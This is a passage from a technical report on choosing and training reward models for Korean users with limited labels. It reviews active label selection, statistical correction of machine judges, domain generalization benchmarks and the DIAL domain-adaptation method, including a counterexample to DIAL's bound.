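2. Compare each candidate's predictions with these labels to form a starting belief, or prior, about how often it confuses each class with each other class. Mix in a weak default assumption, so that the consensus doesn't decide everything.
3. Calculate the probability that each candidate is the most accurate.
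4. For every unlabelled example, consider each possible answer, weighted by how likely it is, and calculate how much it would reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is best. Ask a person to label the example with the largest expected reduction.
5. Update the beliefs about every candidate and repeat from step 3.

CODA, tested on 26 image and text tasks with over 3,500 trained classifiers, beat five other ways of choosing which examples to label on 18 of the tasks. It needed upwards of 70% fewer labels than the previous leading method to find the best model. On more than half the tasks, it found a model within one point of the best using fewer than 25 labels.

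They also compared label-free selectors, including CODA's prior with no labels. The table gives selection gaps in percentage points. The fourth column gives the average gap over 12 shifts between photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art.

| Selector | Photographs to sketches | Photographs to clip art | Average of 12 shifts | New wildlife cameras | Tissue from new hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
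| Source accuracy | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 4.3 |
| DEV | 4.6 | 49.3 | 17.5 | – | – |
| Entropy | 3.1 | 0.3 | 4.4 | – | – |
| EnsV | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 13.1 |
| CODA's prior | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 6.1 | 11.3 |

Choosing a model by source accuracy lost half a point on one shift and almost ten on another. The last two columns come from a benchmark for which the researchers mostly kept datasets where this method was known to work badly. On two datasets they left out, it lost only 0.1 points.

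Fifty labels were enough to avoid the worst of these losses. CODA's gap fell from 6.1 points to 0.9 on the wildlife images and from 11.3 to 0.6 on the tissue images. Labelling 50 random tissue images did equally well, with a gap of 0.5.

The benefit of labels varied by type of task in the averages below, which are calculated from the published results. The seven text tasks include judging whether one sentence paraphrases another.

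| Tasks and method | No labels | 50 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 image shifts, CODA | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 image shifts, random labels | – | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 7 text tasks, CODA | 4.5 | 0.1 | 8.2 |
| 7 text tasks, random labels | – | 2.3 | 1.0 |

On the image shifts, most of CODA's advantage came from the prior, and the first 50 labels added almost nothing. On text the prior was much worse, but 50 labels nearly closed the gap. The jump to 8.2 is due to a single task, telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. On that task, CODA wrongly estimated that the classes were fairly balanced and switched to a model that labeled every sentence ungrammatical and scored 56 points below the best one.

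That failure shouldn't affect reward models judged on each pair in both orders, because the two classes are then exactly balanced. The prior is a bigger concern. If most of the 40 checkpoints favor long answers, the consensus will too, and CODA will start by assigning high probability to the wrong checkpoints. By default it also gives each label little weight, so correcting a bad prior could take many labels.

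*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing between language models that write free text. At each step, it selects for labelling the prompt on which the models most likely to be best give the least similar responses. With two reward models, "similar" means making the same choice, so the method again amounts to labelling disagreements. Across 23 datasets, it needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest alternative. Those tests scored responses against reference answers and didn't cover human preferences.

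### Correcting a machine judge with human labels

The team could also ask a strong language model to judge 10,000 Korean pairs, but treating its answers as human labels can reverse a ranking. Say the judge is right on 80 of 100 pairs, checkpoint A on the same 80 plus 5 more, and B on the same 80 plus 10 more. A agrees with the judge on the 80 pairs both get right and the 15 both get wrong, so it appears 95% accurate. B appears only 90% accurate, although it is more accurate than A. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal always happens when every candidate is right wherever the judge is right.

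Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a way to use such a judge safely. People label a small random sample, which shows how far the judge's results are off, and the team subtracts that error from the results on the large set:

estimate = judged accuracy on the large set + (human accuracy − judged accuracy) on the small set.

Suppose a checkpoint agrees with the judge on 74% of the 10,000 pairs. On 500 other pairs labeled by both the judge and people, it agrees with the judge on 75% and with people on 67%. Its estimated agreement with people is then 74 + (67 − 75) = 66%. As long as the 500 pairs are a random sample of the same data, a poor judge makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

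A very bad judge could make it less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this with a weight λ on the judge's contribution:

estimate = human accuracy on the small set + λ × (judged accuracy on the large set − judged accuracy on the small set).

At λ = 1 this is the original method, and at λ = 0 it ignores the judge. With the best λ and a very large judged set, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of using human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the human and judged scores. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. He also sets a minimum of 15 human labels.

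When choosing between A and B, the number of human labels the judge saves depends on how well it predicts people's choices on the pairs where the two checkpoints disagree. If it matches people on 75% of those pairs, ρ² is about 0.24, and the number of labels needed falls from 196 to roughly 150. At 85%, it falls to roughly 100.

Differences in taste among users limit these savings. If 70% of users prefer one response in each pair, even a judge that always identifies the majority's choice has a ρ² of only about 0.16 against individual labels. Collecting several votes per pair would make the human label less noisy but cost more.

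Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many pairs the judge scores. In their experiments on general language models, larger savings were rare and occurred only when a leading model judged much weaker ones.

Another approach models the judge's mistakes directly. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate how often a language model fails, θ, together with two error rates of the judge. TPR is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of acceptable answers that it flags. The probability that it flags any given answer is

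θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR.

The method finds the values of θ, TPR and FPR that make all the human and judge labels most probable. With few human labels, the estimates of TPR and FPR could be implausible, so the method restricts each to a range. For example, if people find 50 failures and the judge flagged 40 of them, TPR must lie between roughly 72% and 85%. The range narrows as labels accumulate.

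This constrained maximum likelihood method trades a small bias for lower variance. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of competing unstratified methods, including *PPI++*. A version that estimates separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence had up to about 30% lower error than the best competing method. The gains were largest with few labels. All of these tests estimated the failure rate of a single model.

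### Why comparing models is more fragile

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that a correction that works for one model can fail in a comparison of two if the judge's error rates are measured on one model's answers and reused for the other's.

An invented example shows how this could happen with reward models. The judge and checkpoint A both lean towards long answers, while B doesn't.

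| Out of 100 Korean pairs | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and judge both right | 58 | 54 |
| Only the checkpoint right | 8 | 12 |
| Only the judge right | 18 | 22 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 12 |
| True accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 74% | 66% |
| Accuracy after correcting with B's error rates | 83% | 66% |

The last row uses the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

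accuracy = (judged accuracy + specificity − 1) / J, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

Sensitivity is the share of the checkpoint's right choices that the judge marks right, and specificity is the share of its wrong choices that the judge marks wrong. For B these are 54/66 and 22/34, so J is 0.465. Using B's values for A divides the judge's 8-point error by 0.465, which increases it to 17 points. A worse judge has a smaller J, so the formula magnifies any mismatch more.

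Fiedler found the same pattern with two language models answering biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other. A judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. *PPI++*, calibrated separately for each model, correctly put it ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that didn't include the true value.

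Comparing J for the two models can reveal the problem, and in biology the difference was large. But passing this check doesn't rule the problem out. In math, the difference in J was statistically compatible with zero, yet the shared correction produced a clear gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

Reward models all score the same pairs, so one human label shows whether each of the 40 checkpoints was right. The team can therefore measure the judge's error separately for every checkpoint without collecting more labels. This would take more labels with language models that write their own answers, because people have to label each model's answers separately, which is why sharing a correction across those models is tempting.

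### Checking the judge with fewer labels

Before relying on a judge, the team would want to know how closely its scores follow people's. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of labels needed to measure this by choosing a representative set of items. The method draws 20 random subsets of the required size and measures how well the judge's scores correlate with those of other language models on each one. It keeps the subset where this correlation is closest to its value on the full data, and people label only that subset.

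The researchers tested five judges on 15 sets of human ratings, covering stories, summaries and medical text, with 5 to 50 labels at a time. Their estimates of the judges' reliability had 18.7% lower error on average than estimates from randomly chosen items, and reached the same error with 32.5% fewer labels. In one medical case, 25 labels gave as accurate an estimate as 50 labels on randomly chosen items. If an expert charges $500 an hour and takes five minutes per label, using 25 fewer labels saves about $1,040.

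The method had a lower average error than random sampling in 83.8% of comparisons, but a lower error in only 53.8% of individual trials, so a team using it once would have only a slightly better than even chance of beating a random sample. With 50 labels, the advantage in single trials almost disappeared. The method doesn't choose between judges, and the tests used rating scales, not preference pairs. Because the subset it chooses isn't a random sample, the guarantees of prediction-powered inference don't automatically apply.

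### When labels are missing or wrong

All these methods treat the human label as correct. Random mistakes only increase the number of labels needed. If annotators mark the wrong response in 10% of pairs, B's share of the 196 disagreements falls from 60% to 58%, and the test needs about 310 labels. At 20%, it needs about 545.

Mistakes that annotators share are worse than random ones because extra labels don't average them out. If annotators can't follow two difficult proofs and choose the more fluent one, selecting a checkpoint with a thousand of their labels will favor the one that best predicts fluency. Prediction-powered inference would then shift an accurate judge's estimate towards the annotators' error.

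Expert labels can be hard to get. Unell and colleagues cite oncology tasks that take several hours each, and experts still disagree on them. Dorner and colleagues note that experts find new models harder to evaluate as the models' abilities grow. A machine judge doesn't remove this problem, since measuring its errors also takes reliable labels.

For some tasks, the team can label pairs without relying on an annotator's impression. It can write pairs in which one answer about a Korean tax form contains a known error, or use math questions whose answers a program can check. These pairs test whether a checkpoint detects mistakes, but only Korean users' own choices can show whether they prefer a formal tone.

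## Whether domain generalization methods beat careful ordinary training

The team has to decide whether its second recipe, domain generalization, is worth training. It takes more work than ERM because the team has to sort its English pairs into domains such as coding, health and small talk, and tune at least one extra setting. In large tests, domain generalization has usually gained little over ERM with equally careful tuning, but those tests used classifiers, not reward models.

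### How the methods differ from ERM

Let R_k be a reward model's average Bradley–Terry loss on English domain k, and let R be the average of R_k over all domains. If every training batch contains the same number of pairs from each domain, ERM minimizes R.

Feature alignment adds a penalty for differences between the domains' features:

R + λ × (difference between the domains' features),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. CORAL compares the means and covariances of the features. DANN trains a second network to guess which domain each example came from, and trains the features to make it guess badly.

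Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features with which the same final layer is the best one in every domain. Its usual practical form minimizes

R + λ × average of (dR_k/dw)² at w = 1,

where w multiplies all the model's scores. For a reward model, the derivative is zero in a domain if no rescaling of the rewards would lower the loss there, so IRM favors rewards for which one temperature suits every domain. Suppose people choose the longer answer 70% of the time in all three English domains. A model that always gives the longer answer a lead of 0.85 predicts exactly 70%, so its penalty is zero. IRM then has no reason to discard length, even if Korean users prefer short answers.

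GroupDRO minimizes the loss on the worst domain, max R_k, by giving more weight to domains with high losses. Suppose one model has losses of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.75 on three domains, and another has 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62. ERM favors the first model because its average loss is lower (0.55 versus 0.60), while GroupDRO favors the second because its worst loss is lower (0.62 versus 0.75).

Weight averaging keeps ERM's objective but changes which model comes out of training. SWAD averages the weights θ from many consecutive steps, roughly from the point where the loss on held-out source data stops falling to the point where it starts rising:

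averaged weights = (θ_a + … + θ_b) / (b − a + 1).

SWAD's averaged weights tend to lie in a flatter region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. SWAD doesn't use domain labels, so it could equally count as a refinement of ordinary training.

### The DomainBed experiments

By 2020, researchers had tested more than thirty domain generalization algorithms and published the results, but they had used different networks, datasets and selection rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed called DomainBed to compare nine algorithms under the same conditions. They used seven image datasets, which included handwritten digits, wildlife photographs, and objects in photographs, paintings and sketches. In each test, they held out one domain and trained on the others.

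They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and hidden domain. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, and trained 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy on the hidden domains under three selection rules.

| Algorithm | Source validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
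| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD (another feature alignment method) | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| C-DANN (DANN within each class) | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| GroupDRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Mixup (trains on blends of two domains) | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MLDG (rehearses transfer during training) | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |

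No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. The largest lead was MMD's 0.9 points under leave-one-domain-out selection.

Even the small leads depend heavily on one dataset, Colored MNIST, in which a digit's color is correlated with its label, but the correlation is reversed in one of the three domains. With oracle selection, IRM scored 70.2% there and ERM scored 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 1.8 points less than ERM. MMD's leads over ERM under leave-one-domain-out and oracle selection also came entirely from Colored MNIST.

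Most of the difference between the selection rules comes from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, ERM averaged 69.5% with source validation, 68.7% with leave-one-domain-out selection and 70.7% with the oracle. Leave-one-domain-out selection therefore had no advantage over source validation, although it took many more training runs. IRM also lost its lead on Colored MNIST under source validation, scoring 51.8% to ERM's 52.0%. Better models existed, but a developer would have needed target labels to find them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore want every method to come with its own selection rule, and they want researchers to label oracle results clearly.

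ERM also beat the best previously published averages on all four datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared. On Office-Home, for example, it scored 67.5%, compared with 65.5% for the previous best method. They suspect that the improvement came from a larger network, strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images, such as random crops), careful tuning and, for one digit dataset, more training data. When they gave all nine algorithms the same advantages, the others performed about as well as ERM.

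The version published in 2021 covers more algorithms, 14 according to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026). Some results also changed. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists the published accuracies on PACS, a set of photographs and drawings, as 85.5% for ERM, 86.2% for CORAL, 84.4% for GroupDRO and 83.5% for IRM, all within one point of the 2020 results. As in 2020, no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point on average.

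### Improving the baseline further

DomainBed tuned ERM's learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) improved ordinary training further in *ERM++*, raising ERM's average on five of DomainBed's datasets from 64.2% to 68.9% with a network of the same size. They then removed one part of their recipe at a time.

| Part removed | Average accuracy | Loss in points |
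|---|---|---|
| Averaging the weights over training | 65.9% | 3.0 |
| A better pretrained starting model | 67.6% | 1.3 |
| Retraining on the validation data too | 67.7% | 1.2 |
| Updating normalization statistics during training | 68.3% | 0.6 |
| Setting the length of training automatically | 68.4% | 0.5 |
| Training the new output layer first | 68.7% | 0.2 |

They set the training length by watching accuracy on held-out source data. The first two times it stopped improving, they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value, and the third time they stopped training. They then retrained from scratch for the same length with the held-out data included, which raised accuracy on the largest dataset by 5 points.

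In the same comparison, the feature-alignment methods CORAL and DANN changed ordinary ERM's average by +0.3 and -1.6 points, while SWAD, which averages weights, raised it by 2.7. MIRO, which keeps a model's features close to those of the pretrained network, improved ordinary ERM by 1.7 points but improved ERM++, a stronger baseline, by only 0.5.

One of ERM++'s advantages is questionable because Teterwak and colleagues chose its starting model by comparing several models' accuracy on the hidden domains, which is a form of oracle selection. With the standard starting model, ERM++ scores 67.6%, slightly below the 68.1% of MIRO combined with SWAD. Their results show that well-tuned ordinary training can roughly match the best special methods, but they are weaker evidence that it beats them.

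### The evidence from 2026

Dong and colleagues built MMDG-Bench to test models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on six datasets, comparing ERM with eight methods designed for such data. They ran each method with its default settings and ten random ones, then used source validation to choose among these settings. The table gives mean accuracy for one combination of inputs per task.

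| Task | ERM | Best special method | Model trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens: actions filmed in a new kitchen | 59.8% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 71.1% |
| HAC: the same actions by people, animals or cartoons | 68.9% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 92.8% |
| Motor faults under new operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in opinion videos | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |

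Three methods (MOOSA, CMRF and JAT) beat ERM's mean accuracy in all ten combinations of task and inputs with several source domains. MOOSA's average lead was 3.5 points. Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, but that understates some of them, such as the 8.3-point gain on motor faults.

But these wins may not generalize. MBCD, the best method on EPIC-Kitchens, did slightly worse than ERM on motor faults. On HAC, MOOSA's 2.0-point lead was about as large as the variation between random seeds. When Dong and colleagues switched to transformer networks, MOOSA fell about one point behind ERM on both action datasets. The best method led by only 0.7 points on one and 1.5 on the other. Many of the specialized methods also work by balancing video against sound or making each predict the other, which has no obvious equivalent in a text-only reward model.

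On the sentiment task, which includes a change from English to Chinese, ERM scored 63.9% and MOOSA 66.3%, but four of the eight methods did worse than ERM, one by 11.5 points. In a related test with a single English source, removing the text from the Chinese videos never lowered accuracy, so the models were apparently relying on faces and voices. The team can therefore learn little from these results about transferring preferences between languages.

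Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, ran 410,400 experiments on a simpler kind of data, readings from phone motion sensors. Their classifiers had to recognize activities such as walking and climbing stairs in a new dataset or with the phone in a new position on the body. For each of four network designs, they combined 13 training objectives, including ERM, with five ways of initializing the network and four versions of its architecture.

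With everything else unchanged, none of the 12 alternative objectives significantly beat ordinary training (ERM) overall, and several were significantly worse on new datasets. ERM++ came closest to an improvement, gaining 0.8 points. Across all the hyperparameter settings tested, ERM++ beat plain ERM in 52.9% of runs, CORAL in 40.6% and GroupDRO in 39.9%, so a developer who adopted CORAL or GroupDRO without careful tuning would have lost accuracy more often than gained it.

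Changes to the architecture were more promising. A component called DDG, which adjusts the network's filters to each input, significantly raised accuracy on new datasets, by 1.4 points. Combining DDG with ERM++ raised the gain to 2.9 points. On new phone positions, DDG and ERM++ with a form of pretraining gained 4.9 points. These are the best of 260 combinations ranked by target accuracy, so luck probably inflates their gains somewhat. But DDG appeared in all ten leading combinations on new datasets, which would be unlikely if it had no effect.

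Checkpoint selection then lost much of the potential improvement. Among leading combinations that changed the objective, initialization and architecture together, checkpoints chosen by source validation beat plain ERM by 2.3 points on new datasets and 2.0 on new positions. Choosing checkpoints from the same runs by target accuracy would have raised those gains to 4.3 and 7.6 points. If the team's domain generalization recipe has a similar problem, the team may train a better Korean reward model but not select it.

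### Where ordinary training can lose

An average can hide the users a model serves worst. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, point out that an average error of 25% could mean no errors in three quarters of the domains and nothing but errors in the rest. They study a version of ERM that minimizes the highest error on any source domain, as GroupDRO does with the loss. They assume only that some model in the class does reasonably well in every domain, and prove that with enough randomly drawn source domains,

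P(error in a new domain > τ) ≤ γ,

where τ is the highest error the developer will accept and γ is the share of domains allowed to exceed it. The number of domains needed grows at most in proportion to d log(1/α). Here d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class of models is, and α is how far the best model's worst error lies below τ. For a large neural network, d is enormous, so the theorem promises nothing useful from three English domains. Korean also isn't a random draw from a collection of English tasks.

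Training for the worst-performing domain hasn't reliably improved accuracy there. In the published PACS results, GroupDRO, which takes this approach, did worse than ordinary training (ERM) in all four domains, including the hardest. Zhu and colleagues cite results for predicting star ratings from product reviews by new reviewers. At the tenth percentile of reviewers, ranked by accuracy, GroupDRO scored 53.3% and ERM 54.2%, a difference within the margin of error. GroupDRO's average accuracy was 2.0 points lower than ERM's. A team that cares about a particular group should measure that group's accuracy separately, whatever training method it uses.

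Pooled ERM is certain to fall short when the right answer depends on who is judging. Suppose two groups of annotators judge the same kinds of English pairs and each contributes half the data. One group chooses the longer answer 70% of the time, and the other chooses the shorter one 70% of the time. A reward model given only the prompt and responses can't exceed 50% accuracy overall, but one that is also given the annotator's group can reach 70%.

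Zhu and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this loss. If each group's best prediction is more likely to be correct than the runner-up by at least γ, and two randomly drawn groups have different best predictions with probability at least ε, then pooled ERM's lowest possible error is at least γε/2 higher than that of a model with the group information. In the example, γ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and ε is 0.5, so the loss must be at least 10 points, and it is actually 20.

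CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO also ignore the domain when they make a prediction, so this theorem isn't an argument for them. Zhu and colleagues tested them on sentences whose sentiment people had rated on a five-point scale, where the raters disagreed in about 40% of cases. Pooled ERM and GroupDRO both reached 49.1% accuracy, CORAL 48.4% and IRM 48.1%. Adding a description of each annotator, such as age and where they grew up, raised ERM's accuracy to 90.5%.

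The gain was much smaller when the extra information was just a sample of unlabelled text. In their own test on product reviews, showing the model 20 other reviews by the same person raised average accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%. This setup is closer to what the team could do with Korean prompts.

### Why ERM is hard to beat

This is partly because a single classifier can be best in every domain of the usual image benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues prove that knowing the domain can't lower the best achievable error in this case, though it can still help a model too small to learn the ideal classifier. On PACS, adding a description of the image style raised the accuracy of a small pretrained network from 91.7% to 93.3% but had no effect on a large one that already scored 98.6%.

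Pretraining probably matters even more. Most of these models start from a network pretrained on far more varied data than the source domains contain. Training on those domains can erase some of what the network learned, and several parts of ERM++ limit this loss. ERM++ includes weights from early in training in its average, before the model has moved far from its starting point. It also trains the new output layer first, so that the layer's large initial errors don't disrupt the rest of the network.

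The choice of starting model can matter more than any training method discussed here. With one type of transformer, replacing a network pretrained on ImageNet with DINOv2, which was trained on a much larger image collection, raised ERM++'s average from 65.3% to 78.6%. Some of that gain may come from similar images in the pretraining data. Teterwak and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a large public collection of web images typical of what such models train on, and found near-exact copies of 7.5% to 9% of the images they sampled from three DomainBed datasets.

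CLIP, a model pretrained on a collection of images and captions from the web, scored 96.1% on PACS with no further training, and ERM++ training raised this by only 0.1 points. On wildlife photographs, which had no copies in the web collection, training raised CLIP's accuracy from 23.1% to 59.5%. Dong and colleagues found a similar contrast. A large CLIP model with no further training scored 91.1% on HAC, 20 points above any method they trained. On EPIC-Kitchens, the best general model scored 39.7%, compared with 59.8% for ERM.

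For the team, the amount of Korean in the base model's pretraining data therefore probably matters more than the choice between ERM and CORAL. A domain generalization method tested on a better base model may also be credited with gains that came from the base model.

Three English domains also cover very few of the ways domains can differ, so adding domains may help more than changing the method. On EPIC-Kitchens, adding a second source kitchen raised ERM's accuracy by 8.5 points, while the best specialized method gained 5.1. For motor faults, going from one source domain to three gained 27.3 points, compared with 8.3 for the best method. Extra domains also bring extra training data, so variety may not explain the whole gain. Still, if the team can pay for more labels but can't get Korean ones, it might do better to buy pairs in a third language than more English pairs.

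### A careful baseline for a reward model

These results suggest what the team's ERM recipe should include before it tries anything more complicated:

1. Use the same base model for every recipe, and repeat the comparison with at least one other base that has seen plenty of Korean.
2. Pool every relevant labelled dataset. Compare batches that represent the datasets equally with batches that follow their sizes.
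3. Train the new scoring layer alone for a few hundred steps, then train the whole model.
4. Tune the learning rate, weight decay and length of training, with as many trials as the special recipe gets.
5. Average the weights over the later part of each run, and treat the result as another candidate checkpoint.
6. After choosing the settings, retrain on the validation pairs too, keeping a small English test set to catch a failed run.
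7. Repeat the final training with at least three random seeds.

One recipe can appear better than another only because researchers tried it more times. Suppose two recipes are equally good, and Korean accuracy varies between settings with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If researchers run one recipe 20 times and the other once, and select the best run by the same Korean accuracy they report, the first recipe will score 2.8 points higher on average.

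Retraining on the validation pairs is risky because it produces a new model that the team hasn't compared with the others. It is safest for settings that give similar results across seeds. With thousands of English pairs already in the training set, adding a few hundred more may not be worth the risk.

Machine translation may be the closest equivalent of image augmentation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as removing features, since a model trained on altered copies learns to ignore whatever the alterations change. Training on the English pairs in both English and Korean, with the same labels, would teach the reward model to ignore the language of an answer. The team could do this with ordinary ERM, but it would also train the model to treat Korean users' preferences as identical to those of the English annotators.

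## Reward models adapted to a domain without labels

The team's third recipe, unsupervised domain adaptation, trains on labelled English pairs and unlabelled Korean text. David Wu and Sanjiban Choudhury built reward models this way in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, using a method they called DIAL. In their tests, DIAL raised accuracy in Korean, Thai and Chinese by an average of four percentage points, as much as training on target labels did. A real launch would be harder, because their Korean data was translated from their English data.

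### How DIAL trains a reward model

DIAL starts from a small language model, Gemma 2B, and adds two output layers. The reward head turns the model's embedding of a prompt and response into a reward, as in any reward model. The critic head turns the same embedding into a second score that measures how far apart the English and Korean embeddings are.

The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set have to move to match the other set. If all the English embeddings were at 0 on a line and all the Korean ones at 3, the distance would be 3. Moving the Korean ones to 2 would reduce it to 2. Some other measures, such as KL divergence, can be undefined when two sets don't overlap, so training couldn't use them to bring the sets closer together.

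The critic relies on an equivalent definition:

W = max over f of [average of f on English − average of f on Korean],

where f can be any function whose slope never exceeds 1. The critic stands in for f. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Compute embeddings for a batch of labelled English pairs and unlabelled Korean answers.
2. Freeze the language model and train the critic to widen the gap between its average scores for the two languages. A penalty keeps its slope close to 1.
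3. Freeze the critic and train the language model to narrow that gap.
4. Train the language model and the reward head to lower the Bradley–Terry loss on the English pairs.

The language model and the critic are therefore trained against each other, as in DANN, while training on the English labels keeps the embeddings useful for predicting preferences. Wu and Choudhury gave the distance a weight of 0.01 in the total loss and updated the critic three times per round. The developer discards the critic after training.

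In plots of legal questions, a model trained only on English separated the preferred English answers from the rejected ones but left the Korean answers mixed together. DIAL separated preferred from rejected answers in both languages. With a fixed amount of data, accuracy was highest when about 40% was unlabelled Korean and 60% was labelled English.

### Results in four settings

The first three rows show pairwise accuracy. The last shows the rank correlation between the model's rewards and human scores.

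| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal rewrites to original Reddit posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Fragments of student essays to whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

The first row comes from the machine-translated test described earlier, which used questions and answers from three Reddit forums. In Korean alone, DIAL raised average accuracy from 60.7% to 66.3%. Each forum had a test set of 1,000 pairs, so this gain is unlikely to be noise, but the 0.2-point lead over training on target labels could easily be noise.

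The researchers translated the training data too, so nearly every unlabelled Korean answer had a labelled English counterpart. The two languages had the same topics, the same mix of good and bad answers and, by construction, the same preferences, which makes it much safer to match the two sets of embeddings. But if the team's English data is mostly about coding and its Korean prompts are mostly about tax, the critic could push the model to treat tax answers like coding answers.

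The "target labels" in this test are just the English labels attached to translated text, so training on both languages, as the previous section suggested, would need no Korean annotator. A model trained that way averaged 67.9%, 1.8 points better than DIAL. The team should therefore compare any adapted model with one trained on translated pairs, as well as with the source-only model.

In the second setting, which is similar, a language model rewrote Reddit posts in formal English to create the source data, and the original posts were the target. In the third, the ten labelled examples and the 130,000 unlabelled ones came from the same dataset, so the domain didn't change. DIAL's accuracy there ranged from 85.2% to 96.5%, depending on which ten examples it had. This is good evidence that unlabelled data can help when labels are extremely scarce, but the team has thousands of English labels.

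The essay setting was the only one where people scored the source and target texts separately. In that setting, DIAL closed only 14% of the gap to training on target labels, and two simpler methods did about as well. One also trained the model to keep generating the preferred source answers and reached 0.562. The other also trained it to predict the target text and reached 0.558. DIAL had a slightly higher linear correlation, 0.577 against 0.567 for both. All these differences are within the variation between random seeds.

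### Tuning and checkpoint choice

Wu and Choudhury added weight decay to DIAL in the second setting and lowered its learning rate in the third, both times because it helped in "ensuring stability". They tried the same weight decay on the source-only model and saw no improvement, but they don't report trying the lower learning rate on it. They also don't explain how they noticed the instability, which matters because they could have seen an erratic training loss without target labels but would have needed labels to see a drop in Korean accuracy.

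They evaluated the models every 1,000 steps and at the end of each epoch. For the larger forums, three epochs with four source pairs per batch would produce about 15 checkpoints. They don't say which checkpoint they reported or which data they used to choose it. Reporting the last checkpoint, or the one with the best English validation accuracy, would give a fair estimate, but choosing by Korean test accuracy would make DIAL, and probably the baselines, look better than they are. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know how the checkpoint was chosen, though the omission isn't evidence that they used target labels.

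The team has the same choice to make. The critic's distance would be a poor validator because DIAL trains the model to reduce it.

### The bound and its proof

Wu and Choudhury also offer a theoretical guarantee. They define a reward model's error as the average of σ(r(loser) − r(winner)), which is the probability it gives to the wrong response. Their theorem states that

target error ≤ source error + ½KW,

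where K is the most the reward can change per unit of distance between two texts, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the source and target responses, taken with their prompts. Unlike the classic adaptation bound, it has no term that depends on target labels.

The theorem avoids that term partly by assuming that one true reward function determines the winner in both domains. This rules out concept shift, so the theorem doesn't apply to populations A and B, which have opposite preferences about length.

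The proof also has a gap that matters even if the assumption holds. It replaces each comparison with an average over the other responses to the same prompt, then treats this average as the same function in both domains. But the average depends on which responses each domain compares. Take four answers to one question:

| Answer | True reward | Model's reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 2 |
| b | 3 | 1 |
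| c | 2 | 4 |
| d | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the source data compares a with b and c with d, while the target data compares a with c and b with d. Each answer appears equally often in both domains, so W is 0. The model gets both source pairs right and both target pairs wrong. Its source error is 0.27, so by the theorem its target error should be at most 0.27, but the actual target error is 0.88. This could happen if one language model wrote a and b and another wrote c and d. The reward model could rank each writer's answers correctly but score the wrong writer's answers higher when comparing the two writers.

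This counterexample would disappear if both responses in a pair were drawn independently from the same pool, because identical pools would then produce the same distribution of pairs. The bound could still fail when the pools differ slightly, because changing one digit in a tax answer barely alters the text but can turn the better answer into the worse one.

One repair is to measure the distance between whole comparisons, with the winner always listed first. The same argument then gives a valid bound. If the distance between two comparisons is the sum of the distance between their winners and the distance between their losers, the bound has ¼K in place of ½K. But the team can't calculate the distance between comparisons, because it doesn't know which responses win in the target domain, so the case for DIAL rests on its experiments.

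### Aligned embeddings with the wrong reward

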